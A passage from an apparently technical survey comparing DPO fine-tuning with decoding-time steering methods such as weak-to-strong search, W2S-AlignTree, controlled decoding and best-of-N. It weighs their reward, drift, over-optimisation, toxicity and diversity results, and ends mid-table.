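For the IMDb test, Zhou and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with DPO at β = 0.1. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that a review is positive. They sampled the preference labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the less positive review was sometimes labelled as preferred, unlike in the 2023 experiment.

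The GPT-2 pair then guided two larger GPT-2 models, as well as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On the larger GPT-2 models, weak-to-strong search came second to emulated fine-tuning, which worked best with the ratio raised to the fourth power. Emulated fine-tuning could not run on the Llama models because their vocabulary differs from GPT-2's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it did well on sentiment because adjusting single tokens is enough to make small changes of wording, such as "love" for "hate". The comparison also favoured emulated fine-tuning, because they reported its best result from five strengths but used one fixed setting for the search. In their later tests, the search did better on sentiment when it used shorter chunks, or when it kept only one review at a time and sampled 16 continuations.

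### W2S-AlignTree

Chunk-level search can't return to a review it has dropped. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, keep every partial text in a tree and let the search go back to earlier branches. Each round follows the most promising branch to its end, adds several continuations from the large model and scores them with the small models' log-ratio. For sentiment, each continuation is a single token. The search chooses the branch with the highest value of

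R + c × P × √N_parent/(1 + N) × (1 + w × H)

R is the best score found so far along the branch. The rest is a bonus for exploring, which is larger when the large model assigns the branch a high probability (P), when the search has visited the branch few times (N) compared with its parent (N_parent), and when the large model's next token is uncertain (entropy H). The constants c and w set the size of the bonus. At the end, the small models rescore the finished texts from the best branches, and the highest-scoring text becomes the output.

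The guide was again a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its own reviews scored 1.09 before DPO and 4.09 after. Ding and colleagues had each large model write 50-token continuations, and their appendix compares the results with the same models tuned by DPO:

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-16 | Chunk-level search | W2S-AlignTree | Tuned with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 1.95 | 4.03 | 4.70 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
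| GPT2-XL | 1.51 | 3.63 | 4.35 | 4.50 | 4.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.05 | 3.76 | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 4.78 | 4.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.26 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 4.88 |

DPO scored higher on four of the five models, most clearly on GPT2-XL, and lower on Llama-2-7B. On the three largest models, the difference was less than 0.1. A 124-million-parameter guide therefore raised sentiment nearly as much as DPO did in models about 60 times the guide's size.

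These scores are log-odds, so the classifier assigns a review scoring 4.36 a 98.7% probability of being positive, and one scoring 4.79 a 99.2% probability. The tree search's lead over chunk-level search on Qwen2.5-7B is therefore hard to notice in practice. Tuning may also explain part of the lead. Ding and colleagues reported the best of three settings for their own method but kept chunk-level search at its standard setting, which Zhou and colleagues had found was not the best for sentiment.

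Every large model in the table outscored its guide once W2S-AlignTree steered it. However, the guide's score of 4.09 comes from ordinary generation, and the same search might have improved GPT-2's reviews too. The search method also matters, since Llama-3-8B's result fell from 4.80 to 3.29, below best-of-16, when Ding and colleagues passed the average score back up the tree instead of the maximum. W2S-AlignTree searches for one very positive review rather than sampling from the target distribution.

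Best-of-16 in the table also used the small models' score. The classifier was available, so running best-of-16 directly with it would have shown how much the guide's approximation worsened the results.

### Guides trained beside the frozen model

A guide need not be a complete language model tuned with DPO. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, train one to predict whether a continuation will beat the frozen model's greedy continuation, the one it writes by always choosing the likeliest token. Training repeats four steps:

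1. The guided model writes a random number of tokens.
2. The frozen model finishes the text once greedily and several times by sampling.
3. A labeller records which samples beat the greedy version.
4. The guide learns to predict those wins from the unfinished text.

During generation, PITA predicts the odds that a text continuing with each candidate token will beat the greedy text. It raises those odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the token's probability by the result. If texts that start with "surprisingly" win 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so the factor is 4 at β = 1 and 16 at β = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log of a text's odds is its reward minus the greedy text's reward. The greedy reward is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

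The exact factor is the average of odds^(1/β) over all completions, but PITA's guide predicts only the average chance of winning. Suppose a prefix is equally likely to lead to a completion with a 90% chance of winning or one with a 10% chance. The average chance is 50%, so PITA's factor is 1, while the exact factor at β = 1 is (9 + 0.11)/2 ≈ 4.6. Controlled decoding undervalues prefixes with uncertain endings for a similar reason.

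Bobbili and colleagues compare PITA with DPO only on a path-finding puzzle. A GPT-2 model reads a list of connections and must write the route from a central point to a given end. Before steering, the model picks a branch at random, so it solves half of the puzzles with two branches and a fifth of those with five. PITA solved more than 99% in every version. DPO solved 38% with two branches and none with three or five, because training had reduced the probability of valid routes to almost zero. The learning rate may have contributed, since it was 100 times the one Zhou and colleagues used for DPO on film reviews. A puzzle with one correct route also has little in common with positive sentiment, which many different texts can express.

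Their IMDb test has no DPO baseline, and the guide and the model it guided each had 1.1 billion parameters. PITA raised the mean classifier score from −0.52 to 0.01, on a scale that usually runs from −3 to 3. A guide trained on the classifier's actual scores reached 0.22, while one trained on a reward model fitted to the preference pairs reached only −0.44. Skipping the reward model therefore helped when only pairs were available, but the scores again contained useful information that the pairs lacked.

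*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) uses a much smaller guide, a three-layer network that predicts the reward of the finished text. Its input is the frozen model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes just before choosing a token. At each token, Pref-CTRL makes 100 small changes to the hidden state that raise the predicted reward, and the frozen model chooses the token from the edited state.

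The training loss has three parts. The first fits the predicted value V of a text to a reward model's score, so the method still needs a reward model. The second, −log σ(V(y_w) − V(y_l)), raises V for the preferred text above V for the rejected one. The third keeps V for the model's own text close to V for the preferred text, to discourage the model from producing text whose value is overestimated.

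Ashrafi and colleagues compared Pref-CTRL with DPO on two models and two sets of human preferences, one from Reddit answers and one from helpful and harmless dialogue. Three language models judged the replies against the ones people had preferred. DPO had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average across all 12 was 1.8 points higher. Pref-CTRL had the higher average reward on the dialogue data, but the reward model that gave those scores had also helped train Pref-CTRL's guide. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, which is somewhat generous. DPO might also have done better with more tuning, since they trained it with small add-on weights (LoRA adapters) and a single β.

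### Getting more from models already tuned with DPO

When a DPO-tuned model and its reference are both available, their log-ratio can guide the tuned model itself. This helps because the target distribution still reflects the reference model's probabilities, which is why "long" stayed more likely than "a delight" in the running example at β = 1.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* removes this inherited preference by choosing the token with the highest ratio of tuned to reference probability. On its own, this rule can select nonsense. A token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a log-ratio of 2.3, far above the 0.69 for "surprisingly" in the table of next tokens. The method therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the tuned model's highest next-token probability. In the table that threshold is 0.04, so the method chooses "surprisingly".

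The method earned a higher average reward than greedy decoding from the DPO model, best-of-2 and a form of emulated fine-tuning, for four models on six preference datasets. In one study, 40 human raters preferred its replies to those of greedy DPO 59% of the time. The method was less reliable with the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When that model was trained on one of the datasets, GPT-4 preferred the method's replies to greedy DPO's only 44% of the time. None of these tests concerned sentiment, but they show that standard decoding can leave unused part of what a model learns from DPO.

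Several DPO models can also work together. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, tune one model for each attribute from a shared reference model, and let the user set the balance during generation. At each step, they choose the token with the highest value of

π₁(token)^w₁ × π₂(token)^w₂ × …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. If every model has reached its own target distribution, multiplying the probabilities of whole texts in this way and normalising gives the target distribution for the weighted average of the rewards. Choosing one token at a time only approximates the best text under that distribution.

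Suppose the model tuned for positive reviews gives "long", "watchable" and "surprisingly" probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and the model tuned for politeness gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. With equal weights, each probability is raised to the power 0.5 before multiplying. The products are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.20, so the choice is "watchable".

In a safety test, Shi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with DPO for helpful replies and another for safe ones. Mixing the models' predictions generally gave a better trade-off than averaging their parameters. Retraining did slightly better, but it has to be repeated for each new balance between helpfulness and safety. A model's mixing weight can also be negative, which steers the output away from the attribute that model was trained for. This gives users more control, but it also lets someone use a model tuned for safety to help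 produce unsafe text.

### Does the guide pass on its errors?

Errors that the two small models share cancel in the ratio. If GPT-2 writes clumsy sentences both before and after DPO, the score does not favour clumsiness. This helps explain how a weak guide can improve a much stronger model. In a chat test by Zhou and colleagues, a tuned 7-billion-parameter guide had a length-corrected win rate of only 13.2% against GPT-4 Turbo, but it raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%.

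Errors introduced by DPO do not cancel. In one example from the IMDb test, the guide picked a review containing the words "I'm not sure if it is a good movie" as the best of 16 by Llama-2-7B. The classifier scored that review −1.65.

Ding and colleagues give a condition under which the guide ranks texts correctly. The tuned small model's distribution must be proportional to a power of the ideal tuned large model's, and the two untuned models must be related by the same power. They accept that real models meet this condition only roughly, but argue that small errors will not change the ranking. This argument is weaker near the end of a search, when the remaining candidates have similar scores and a small error can change their order.

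There are two further reasons to expect errors in GPT-2's scores. First, GPT-2 learned from pairs of reviews written by a GPT-2 model but has to score reviews by Llama or Qwen, and the DPO loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of texts outside its training pairs. Second, the score of an unfinished review also reflects how GPT-2 would finish it. GPT-2 might follow "surprisingly" with "dull" half the time, while Llama nearly always writes "good". Even a perfectly trained guide would then undervalue "surprisingly" for Llama.

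Guidance can lower a model's score on harder tasks. When GPT-2 guided Llama-2-7B-chat in writing summaries, the score fell from 2.14 without guidance to 1.81 with best-of-16 and 1.33 with chunk-level search, although W2S-AlignTree raised it to 2.78. On general instructions, a guide with 0.5 billion parameters lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 1.45 to 1.14 even with W2S-AlignTree.

In Ding and colleagues' sentiment tests, every guided model did at least as well as its unguided version. The tuned GPT-2 used as the guide outscored all eight unguided large models, with 4.09 against 2.85 for the best of them. Sentiment is therefore a favourable case for small guides, and the results may not hold for attributes that a small model cannot learn well.

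### Does the large model drift more than the small one did?

The strength of the steering affects the answer as much as the guide does. In the table of next tokens, DPO moves the small model by 0.16 nats, and emulated fine-tuning with the plain ratio moves the large model by 0.11 nats. Raising the ratio to the fourth power, the strength that worked best on IMDb, moves the large model by 1.0 nat, about six times as far as DPO moves the small model. Always choosing "surprisingly" would move the large model by 2.1 nats.

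Zhou and colleagues rely on the limited number of candidates to keep the large model close to its original distribution, and warn that strong steering can still cause large drift. Under the best-of-N bound, choosing the best of 16 complete reviews allows at most 1.8 nats of drift. Choosing the best of 16 continuations every five tokens allows up to 1.8 nats per chunk, or about 18 for a 50-token review. The actual drift may be much lower, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues reports it for their sentiment tests. Choosing the best token at each step does not define a distribution to sample from, so Shi and colleagues could not measure drift directly for their mixtures and printed example replies instead.

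PITA reports both drift and accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter guide steering an 8-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. After one round of training the guide, the model drifted by 18.4 and reached 74.8% accuracy. After two rounds, drift was down to 6.15 and accuracy was up to 77.1%. A guide trained on true scores did better still, with a drift of 2.65 and 78.4% accuracy. A poor guide can therefore push a large model a long way for little benefit, and the final score alone would not show this.

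## Which approach gains more of the attribute for the same drift

Supporters of fine-tuning and of sampling both claim the better trade-off. In the 2023 sentiment sweep, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of drift, but it was compared only with other fine-tuning methods. When Mudgal and colleagues compared DPO with controlled decoding, controlled decoding had the better trade-off. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found the same for best-of-N on film reviews. All these comparisons depend on drift figures, which researchers obtain differently for different methods.

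### Where the drift figures come from

Researchers use samples to estimate how far a tuned model has drifted. The same method works for tokenwise control, which computes a probability for every token it might choose. Best-of-N doesn't provide these probabilities, so most papers use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N instead.

The formula comes from ranking texts by reward. Let v be the share of the reference model's texts that score no higher than a given text. For a single draw, v is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, v has density N × v^(N−1), and best-of-N multiplies the text's reference probability by this same factor. The drift is the average logarithm of that factor, log N + (N − 1) × (average of log v). Since log v averages −1/N for the best of N draws, the drift is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.86 at N = 128.

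The formula gives only an upper bound on drift, because repeats among the N draws reduce the true value. Beirami and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally likely responses, where the drift cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats) but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. When the formula overstates drift, it shifts best-of-N's curve to the right on a plot of reward against drift, which makes the method look worse than it is.

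The formula overstates the drift only slightly for film reviews. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no review has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 128 is at most about 0.03 nats. The formula is much less accurate for prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues propose a closer estimate for these cases, based on the reference model's probability for the selected text.

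For blockwise control, the bound applies to each block and adds up across blocks, so three blocks with K = 16 give a total bound of 5.5 nats. Short blocks are more likely to repeat among the K samples, so the bound tends to overstate their drift more.

### The controlled decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the frozen model and as the starting point for the prefix scorer. They compared tokenwise control, blockwise control and best-of-N against PPO, DPO and IPO. They trained DPO and IPO online, on pairs of fresh replies labelled by the reward, which made them stronger baselines than DPO on a fixed dataset. They varied the steering strength for every method and considered only drift below 10 nats, because policies show clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

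In the first test, the reward was the logarithm of a reply's length. Length was chosen because a program can measure it exactly, so no method could gain by exploiting errors in the reward. Both tokenwise methods, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q, achieved more reward for their drift than PPO, DPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, and with K = 6 it produced about the same length and drift as best-of-50. The bounds are consistent with this if a typical reply had about three blocks, since three blocks at 0.96 nats each come to about 2.9 nats, as does the bound for best-of-50.

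The second test rewarded helpful and harmless replies, using a reward model trained on human preferences. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the replies against those of the unsteered model. The third test did the same for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Test | Best trade-off | Blockwise control | Tokenwise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Best-of-N and blockwise CD-Q | CD-Q matched best-of-N; CD-FUDGE did worse | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO |
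| Helpful and harmless replies | Best-of-N | Clearly better than PPO and IPO | Little better than fine-tuning |
| Summaries | Best-of-N | CD-Q beat IPO | Not compared |

The advantage of tokenwise control therefore largely disappeared once the reward was harder to predict. This may be because the prefix scorers were worse than the reward model at identifying which finished reply people had preferred. On the helpfulness test, smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same drift.

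Some of the gain in helpfulness came with longer replies. When Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to keep the length unchanged, the win rate fell.

They also point out that measuring drift over the whole text favours fine-tuning, because PPO, DPO and IPO penalise that drift directly, whereas controlled decoding penalises drift one token at a time. Sampling still gained more length for the same drift, even though the figures for its drift were upper bounds.

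None of the three tests measured sentiment, which the paper uses only to illustrate the method. Length, like sentiment, has an exact reward, so the same one of two replies always wins. The preference labels are therefore fixed, which weakens DPO's control over drift. But unlike sentiment, length can be increased at any point if the model keeps writing, so a good result on length is only moderate evidence that the method would do as well on positive reviews.

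### Control on top of a DPO-tuned model

Mudgal and colleagues also applied blockwise CD-Q, without retraining the prefix scorer, to a model already tuned with DPO for helpful and harmless replies. With K = 8, the combination had a total drift of about 5 nats, half from DPO and half from the blockwise selection. It did about as well as blockwise CD-Q with K = 32 on the untuned model. The combination had the best curve overall, but its lead over blockwise CD-Q alone was narrow and appeared only at higher drift.

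That narrow lead may come from how they calculated drift. They added DPO's drift to the blockwise bound, but this sum can underestimate the total drift. DPO's drift is an average over texts that DPO would normally write, while the selection step favours high-reward texts, whose probability DPO has usually raised most.

The running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose DPO has reached the target distribution at β = 0.5, with a drift of 0.30 nats, and best-of-4 then selects among its texts. Adding the best-of-4 bound of 0.64 nats gives an estimate of 0.94 nats. The actual distribution is 0.01 for "long", 0.18 for "watchable" and 0.81 for "a delight", which is 1.59 nats from the reference model. The saving in samples is real, but a lead this narrow at equal drift could disappear if the drift were measured directly.

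Another test used the same number of parallel samples, K, for both approaches. On length, blockwise CD-Q with the frozen model beat best-of-K with a DPO model at K = 4, 8 and 16, by a margin that grew with K. On helpfulness, blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K performed about equally well when both used DPO models and K = 4.

For sentiment, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) tests a related combination, using a controller to edit the internal states of a DPO-tuned review model as it writes. On 2,048 test prompts, a controller trained on the model before DPO and then moved to the DPO model reached a sentiment reward of 0.945 at a drift of 0.033 per token. A controller trained on the DPO model itself reached 0.963 at 0.043. Stronger control could raise sentiment above DPO's level, but it also increased drift, so some of the gain may come from accepting more drift rather than from a better trade-off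 between the two.

### Best-of-N and DPO on film reviews

Amini, Vieira and colleagues come closest to a direct answer for sentiment. They used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb, with a classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. For DPO, they built preference pairs from six sampled reviews for each of 5,000 openings. They varied β for DPO and PPO and N for best-of-N, then tested all three on 512 new openings. Best-of-N had the most favourable combination of reward, win rate and drift.

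They then used PPO to train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that one draw from it would resemble the best of N draws from the reference model. They called this variational best-of-N. It came closer to real best-of-N than any other fine-tuned model, and accounted for half of the points on the fine-tuned models' frontier, whether they plotted win rate or mean reward. DPO accounted for more of the points than PPO on one measure (42% against 4%) and fewer on the other (10% against 33%).

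Another way of changing the weights got closer to sampling's result than DPO did, so DPO's deficit does not seem to be a general limit of changing the weights. The outcome also depends on how success is measured, even among methods trained for the same attribute on the same model. PPO ran with a software library's default settings, so its results probably understate what reinforcement learning can do here. Best-of-N could also use the classifier on each test review, while DPO learned only from comparisons made in advance.

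### Why best-of-N can be close to optimal

Best-of-N was not designed to solve the shared objective, which makes its strong results surprising. Amini, Vieira and colleagues explain part of the connection. They show that imitating best-of-N is close to maximising

(N − 1) × E[log F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where F(y) is the share of the reference model's texts that score lower than y. This is the shared objective with log F in place of the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N is therefore solving nearly the same problem, but with a reward based on rank.

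*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* shows when the difference between best-of-N and the optimal policy stops mattering. If each token is an independent draw from one fixed distribution and adds an amount to the reward that depends only on which token it is, then only the proportions of the tokens matter. In a text of m tokens, the reference model produces a mix that is δ nats per token away from its usual mix with probability of roughly e^(−mδ), so N = e^(mδ) texts are likely to include mixes up to that distance but not more distant ones. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of those mixes, and so does the optimal policy with a drift of mδ.

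The result requires long texts, independent tokens, an additive reward and a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token review would need about 150 samples, and a 200-token review about 490 million. The proof shows only that the divergence between the two distributions becomes negligible per token, so the total over a long text could remain noticeable.

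*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* relaxes two of these conditions. Each token can depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward can depend on short runs of tokens, so "not good" can score differently from "good". The theorem still does not cover a review whose last sentence reverses everything before it.

For short outputs, the evidence is mostly numerical. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* reports experiments with random models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal distribution for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten, the distance could be larger, but it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 2026 paper proves that for single-token outputs with no tied rewards, the two distributions are identical only if the amount by which rewards fall short of their maximum is exponentially distributed with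 mean β(N − 1). A classifier's probability cannot meet this condition exactly, because it cannot fall below zero, while an exponentially distributed shortfall has no upper limit.

Beirami and colleagues measure optimality by win rate against the reference model, and this choice matters for sentiment. They compare best-of-N with a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws texts until one passes a threshold. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are positive, and the threshold is "positive":

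| Method | Drift | Win rate against the reference model | Share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 80% | 94% |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 0.69 nats | 75% | 100% |

Best-of-4 has the higher win rate because it selects the most positive of four reviews, even when several are already positive. Someone who only needs a positive review gains nothing from that extra selection. At a drift of 0.64 nats, the best possible distribution would produce a positive review 99% of the time. Best-of-N is therefore much closer to optimal for raising the win rate than for producing positive reviews.

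Where best-of-N is close to the ideal frontier, DPO can at most slightly outperform it. If DPO does much worse, its training has missed its target, since the theory gives no reason to expect a large deficit when training works well.

### Best-of-Nash and a DPO-tuned Llama 3

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, compare sampling with a DPO-tuned model of 8 billion parameters. They replace the reward with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. Unlike a single score for each response, a preference model can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

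Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from the frozen model and compares every pair using a preference model. It then computes a Nash equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each response, and returns one response drawn with those probabilities. None of the N responses can beat this random draw more than half the time. If one response beats all the others, the method returns it.

A language model judged the summaries of 100 Reddit posts against the dataset's reference summaries. The expected win rate, which counts a draw as half a win, rose from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. That approached the result for the same Llama 3 model tuned with DPO.

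Two other datasets showed larger gains over the untuned model, but Hosseini and colleagues warn against comparing those results with DPO's because the DPO model had trained on both datasets. Their caution is fair, but the remaining comparison is on summarisation, which was not in the DPO model's listed training data, so a DPO model tuned for summaries might have done better. A sample of 100 posts is also too small to settle a difference of a few points.

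The study did not measure drift, so it cannot show which method gains more at equal drift. Any rule that picks one of N draws can raise a text's probability by at most a factor of N, so Best-of-Nash with 64 samples drifts by at most log 64 ≈ 4.2 nats. There is no corresponding figure for the DPO model.

The equilibrium calculation added little on the summaries. A simpler rule, which picks the response with the highest average chance of beating the others, reached 72.5%. In about 74% of the 64-response sets that Hosseini and colleagues examined, that response beat every other one, so both rules chose the same text. Most of the improvement therefore came from having 64 responses to choose from and a good enough preference model.

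### When reward rises and quality falls

A higher reward at the same drift is useful only if the reward still reflects what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when a method keeps raising an imperfect reward while the quality of the text falls. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues established in 2023 that true reward grows roughly with the square root of drift, then declines beyond some threshold.

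DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As drift increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. When the drift penalty was weak, the models often performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse with further training.

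The win rates fitted a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R = d × (a − b log d), with d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1, so it starts to fall at a lower drift when b is larger relative to a.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and drifted less at the same setting, as its fixed gap would suggest. The largest model was also less affected than the smallest. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were of little use for detecting over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the loss's weak control over texts outside the training pairs.

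Best-of-N can also over-optimise. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimated reward of the chosen response kept rising with N while its actual quality got worse. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's reviews is a jumble of cheerful words that the classifier scores highest of all. The chance of returning such a review would be 0.4% for best-of-4, 12% for best-of-128 and 63% for best-of-1,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the target distribution at β = 0.5 would produce one at most 0.7% of the time, however many samples the user draws.

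Best-of-Nash has the same problem, even though it compares pairs of responses. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any sampling method's loss grows with the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how rarely the frozen model writes the responses that matter. Drawing more samples cannot remove this loss, because it comes from mistakes in the preference model.

The two IMDb comparisons would not reveal over-optimisation by either method, because the classifier that labelled the training data or chose among the samples also scored the results. Human readers, or a second classifier not used for steering, could show whether the higher-scoring reviews were more positive or only better suited to the first classifier.

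## What each approach does to variety and fluency

A classifier scores reviews one at a time, so a model can keep a high average score while writing much the same review for every request. Critics of fine-tuning argue that it often achieves the attribute by narrowing what the model writes. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies in which models wrote less varied text after RLHF or DPO than before. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some families of models lose more variety in the supervised training before DPO than in DPO itself, and that supervised training can also leave a model's output more varied than the text it is meant to match.

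### Detoxification with DPO and with TRACE

Weng and colleagues compared DPO with their sampling method, TRACE, which reweights each token by looking ahead through a simpler model. They gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity test set, and drew 25 continuations of each. They did the same with 1,000 openings for Gemma-2B, a newer Google model.

| Model | Method | Share of openings with any toxic continuation | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct 2-grams | Distinct 3-grams |
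|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Unsteered | 0.254 | 0.385 | 25.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Large | DPO | 0.026 | 0.180 | 21.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 Large | TRACE | 0.026 | 0.187 | 27.51 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Unsteered | 0.23 | 0.359 | 15.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.06 | 0.222 | 14.39 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | TRACE | 0.02 | 0.189 | 17.68 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

On GPT-2 Large, DPO and TRACE reduced toxicity about equally well, but only DPO made the continuations noticeably more alike. Entropy, which Weng and colleagues measured only on this model, fell from 52.06 to 39.52 under DPO and was 52.54 under TRACE. If these figures are in nats, DPO cut the effective number of continuations for a typical prompt by a factor of about 280,000, though a very large number remained.

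Removing toxic text does not require losing this much variety. Before steering, only a quarter of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, so most of what GPT-2 wrote was already harmless. An ideal filter would keep the harmless texts in their original proportions. DPO's lower variety may also make its toxicity figures look slightly better, since they depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

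Some of the narrowing may come from the training pairs rather than from DPO itself. Weng and colleagues adapted a method that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced for making these pairs. GPT-2 writes the preferred text greedily, always choosing the most likely token, and a version of GPT-2 pushed toward toxicity writes the rejected text. A model can therefore lower its DPO loss by becoming more predictable as well as less toxic. This doesn't apply to the IMDb pairs, since both texts in a pair come from ordinary sampling. Better tuning might also have preserved more variety.

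Leaving the model's weights unchanged does not guarantee variety either. In the same comparison, FUDGE scored 0.78 on distinct 2-grams with GPT-2 Large, slightly below PPO's 0.80, and its perplexity fell to 12.97. GeDi, which guides the frozen model with smaller models trained on the attribute, scored higher on variety (0.84) but raised perplexity to 60.03.

TRACE also raises perplexity. An optional setting sharpens its look-ahead probabilities so the model avoids risky continuations more strictly. This reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 0.026 to 0.016 but raised perplexity from 27.51 to 29.83. In another test, Weng and colleagues asked for text that was both non-toxic and political. At the stronger setting for political content, perplexity reached 32.78, compared with 25.74 for the unsteered model, while distinct 2-grams stayed at 0.87.

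### Fluent or just predictable?

DPO had lower perplexity than TRACE on both models. Weng and colleagues treat this normally favourable result as a warning sign because DPO's variety and entropy also fell.

Perplexity and entropy are both based on average negative log-probabilities, so they tend to fall together when a model concentrates on common phrasing. Low perplexity and low entropy are therefore partly the same finding, and neither can distinguish a review that keeps repeating "great film" from a well-written review that the model produces repeatedly.

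A judge that reads the text can tell these apart. Weng and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini all 25 of Gemma-2B's continuations for an opening and asked it to rate the set from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Unsteered | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity | 4.39 | 4.65 | 4.69 |
| Fluency | 3.76 | 3.94 | 3.72 |
| Diversity | 2.93 | 2.86 | 2.94 |

DPO received the highest fluency rating, above the unsteered model. As Weng and colleagues say, TRACE's fluency stayed closer to the unsteered model's, but a higher rating on this scale means better text. DPO's result suggests that Gemma-2B's individual continuations read more smoothly after DPO but were more like one another. Repetition within a text is a more serious concern for PPO and Quark, because their perplexity on GPT-2 Large was about half the unsteered model's.

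The judge's diversity ratings also differed little, although DPO had cut Gemma-2B's distinct 2-grams from 0.86 to 0.74. The continuations may have shared phrases but still differed in content, or the judge may have been insensitive to variety, since all three ratings were within 0.08 of one another. Without human ratings, there is stronger evidence that DPO reduces variety of wording than that it reduces variety of ideas.

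### Two ways to miss the target

Distinct n-grams and entropy do not show whether a model has lost texts that it should still write. For that, researchers can measure the KL divergence between the steered distribution π and the target π*, which has two directions:

- KL(π ‖ π*) averages over the texts that the steered model writes. It is large when the model often writes texts that are rare under the target.
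- KL(π* ‖ π) averages over the texts that the target calls for. It is large when the model rarely writes texts that are common under the target.

Mode-dropping means losing a whole cluster of texts that belongs in the target. The running example shows why this can go unnoticed. At β = 0.5, the target gives "watchable" a probability of 0.38, more than any other continuation. Suppose a policy writes "watchable" only once in 1,000 times and keeps the other two continuations in the same proportion to each other. KL(π ‖ π*) is then 0.47 nats and KL(π* ‖ π) is 1.95. If the policy writes "watchable" only once in a million times, KL(π ‖ π*) barely changes, to 0.48, but KL(π* ‖ π) rises to 4.57.

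Training that minimises KL(π ‖ π*) is called mode-seeking, and training that minimises KL(π* ‖ π) is called mode-covering. Both have the same optimum, π = π*, so the difference matters only when training falls short of it. The terms describe only tendencies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a mode-seeking update moves one cluster toward the target and leaves the model's older cluster alone, while a mode-covering update moves probability away from the older cluster.

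Zhao and colleagues measured both directions for several methods on three tests. In the sentiment test, GPT2-Medium continued the words "I bought this", and the target favoured text that a classifier would label a one-star review. The other two tests used a small model that writes children's stories. For one, it had to write toxic stories. For the other, infilling, it had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into a given 10-token passage.

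Two methods in the table fine-tune the model: PPO, which minimises KL(π ‖ π*), and distributional policy gradient, which minimises KL(π* ‖ π). The others leave the model frozen and multiply its token probabilities by a twist function, which predicts how well an unfinished text will turn out. Each cell gives KL(π ‖ π*) first and KL(π* ‖ π) second, in nats, and lower is better.

| Method | One-star reviews | Toxic stories | Infilling |
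|---|---|---|---|
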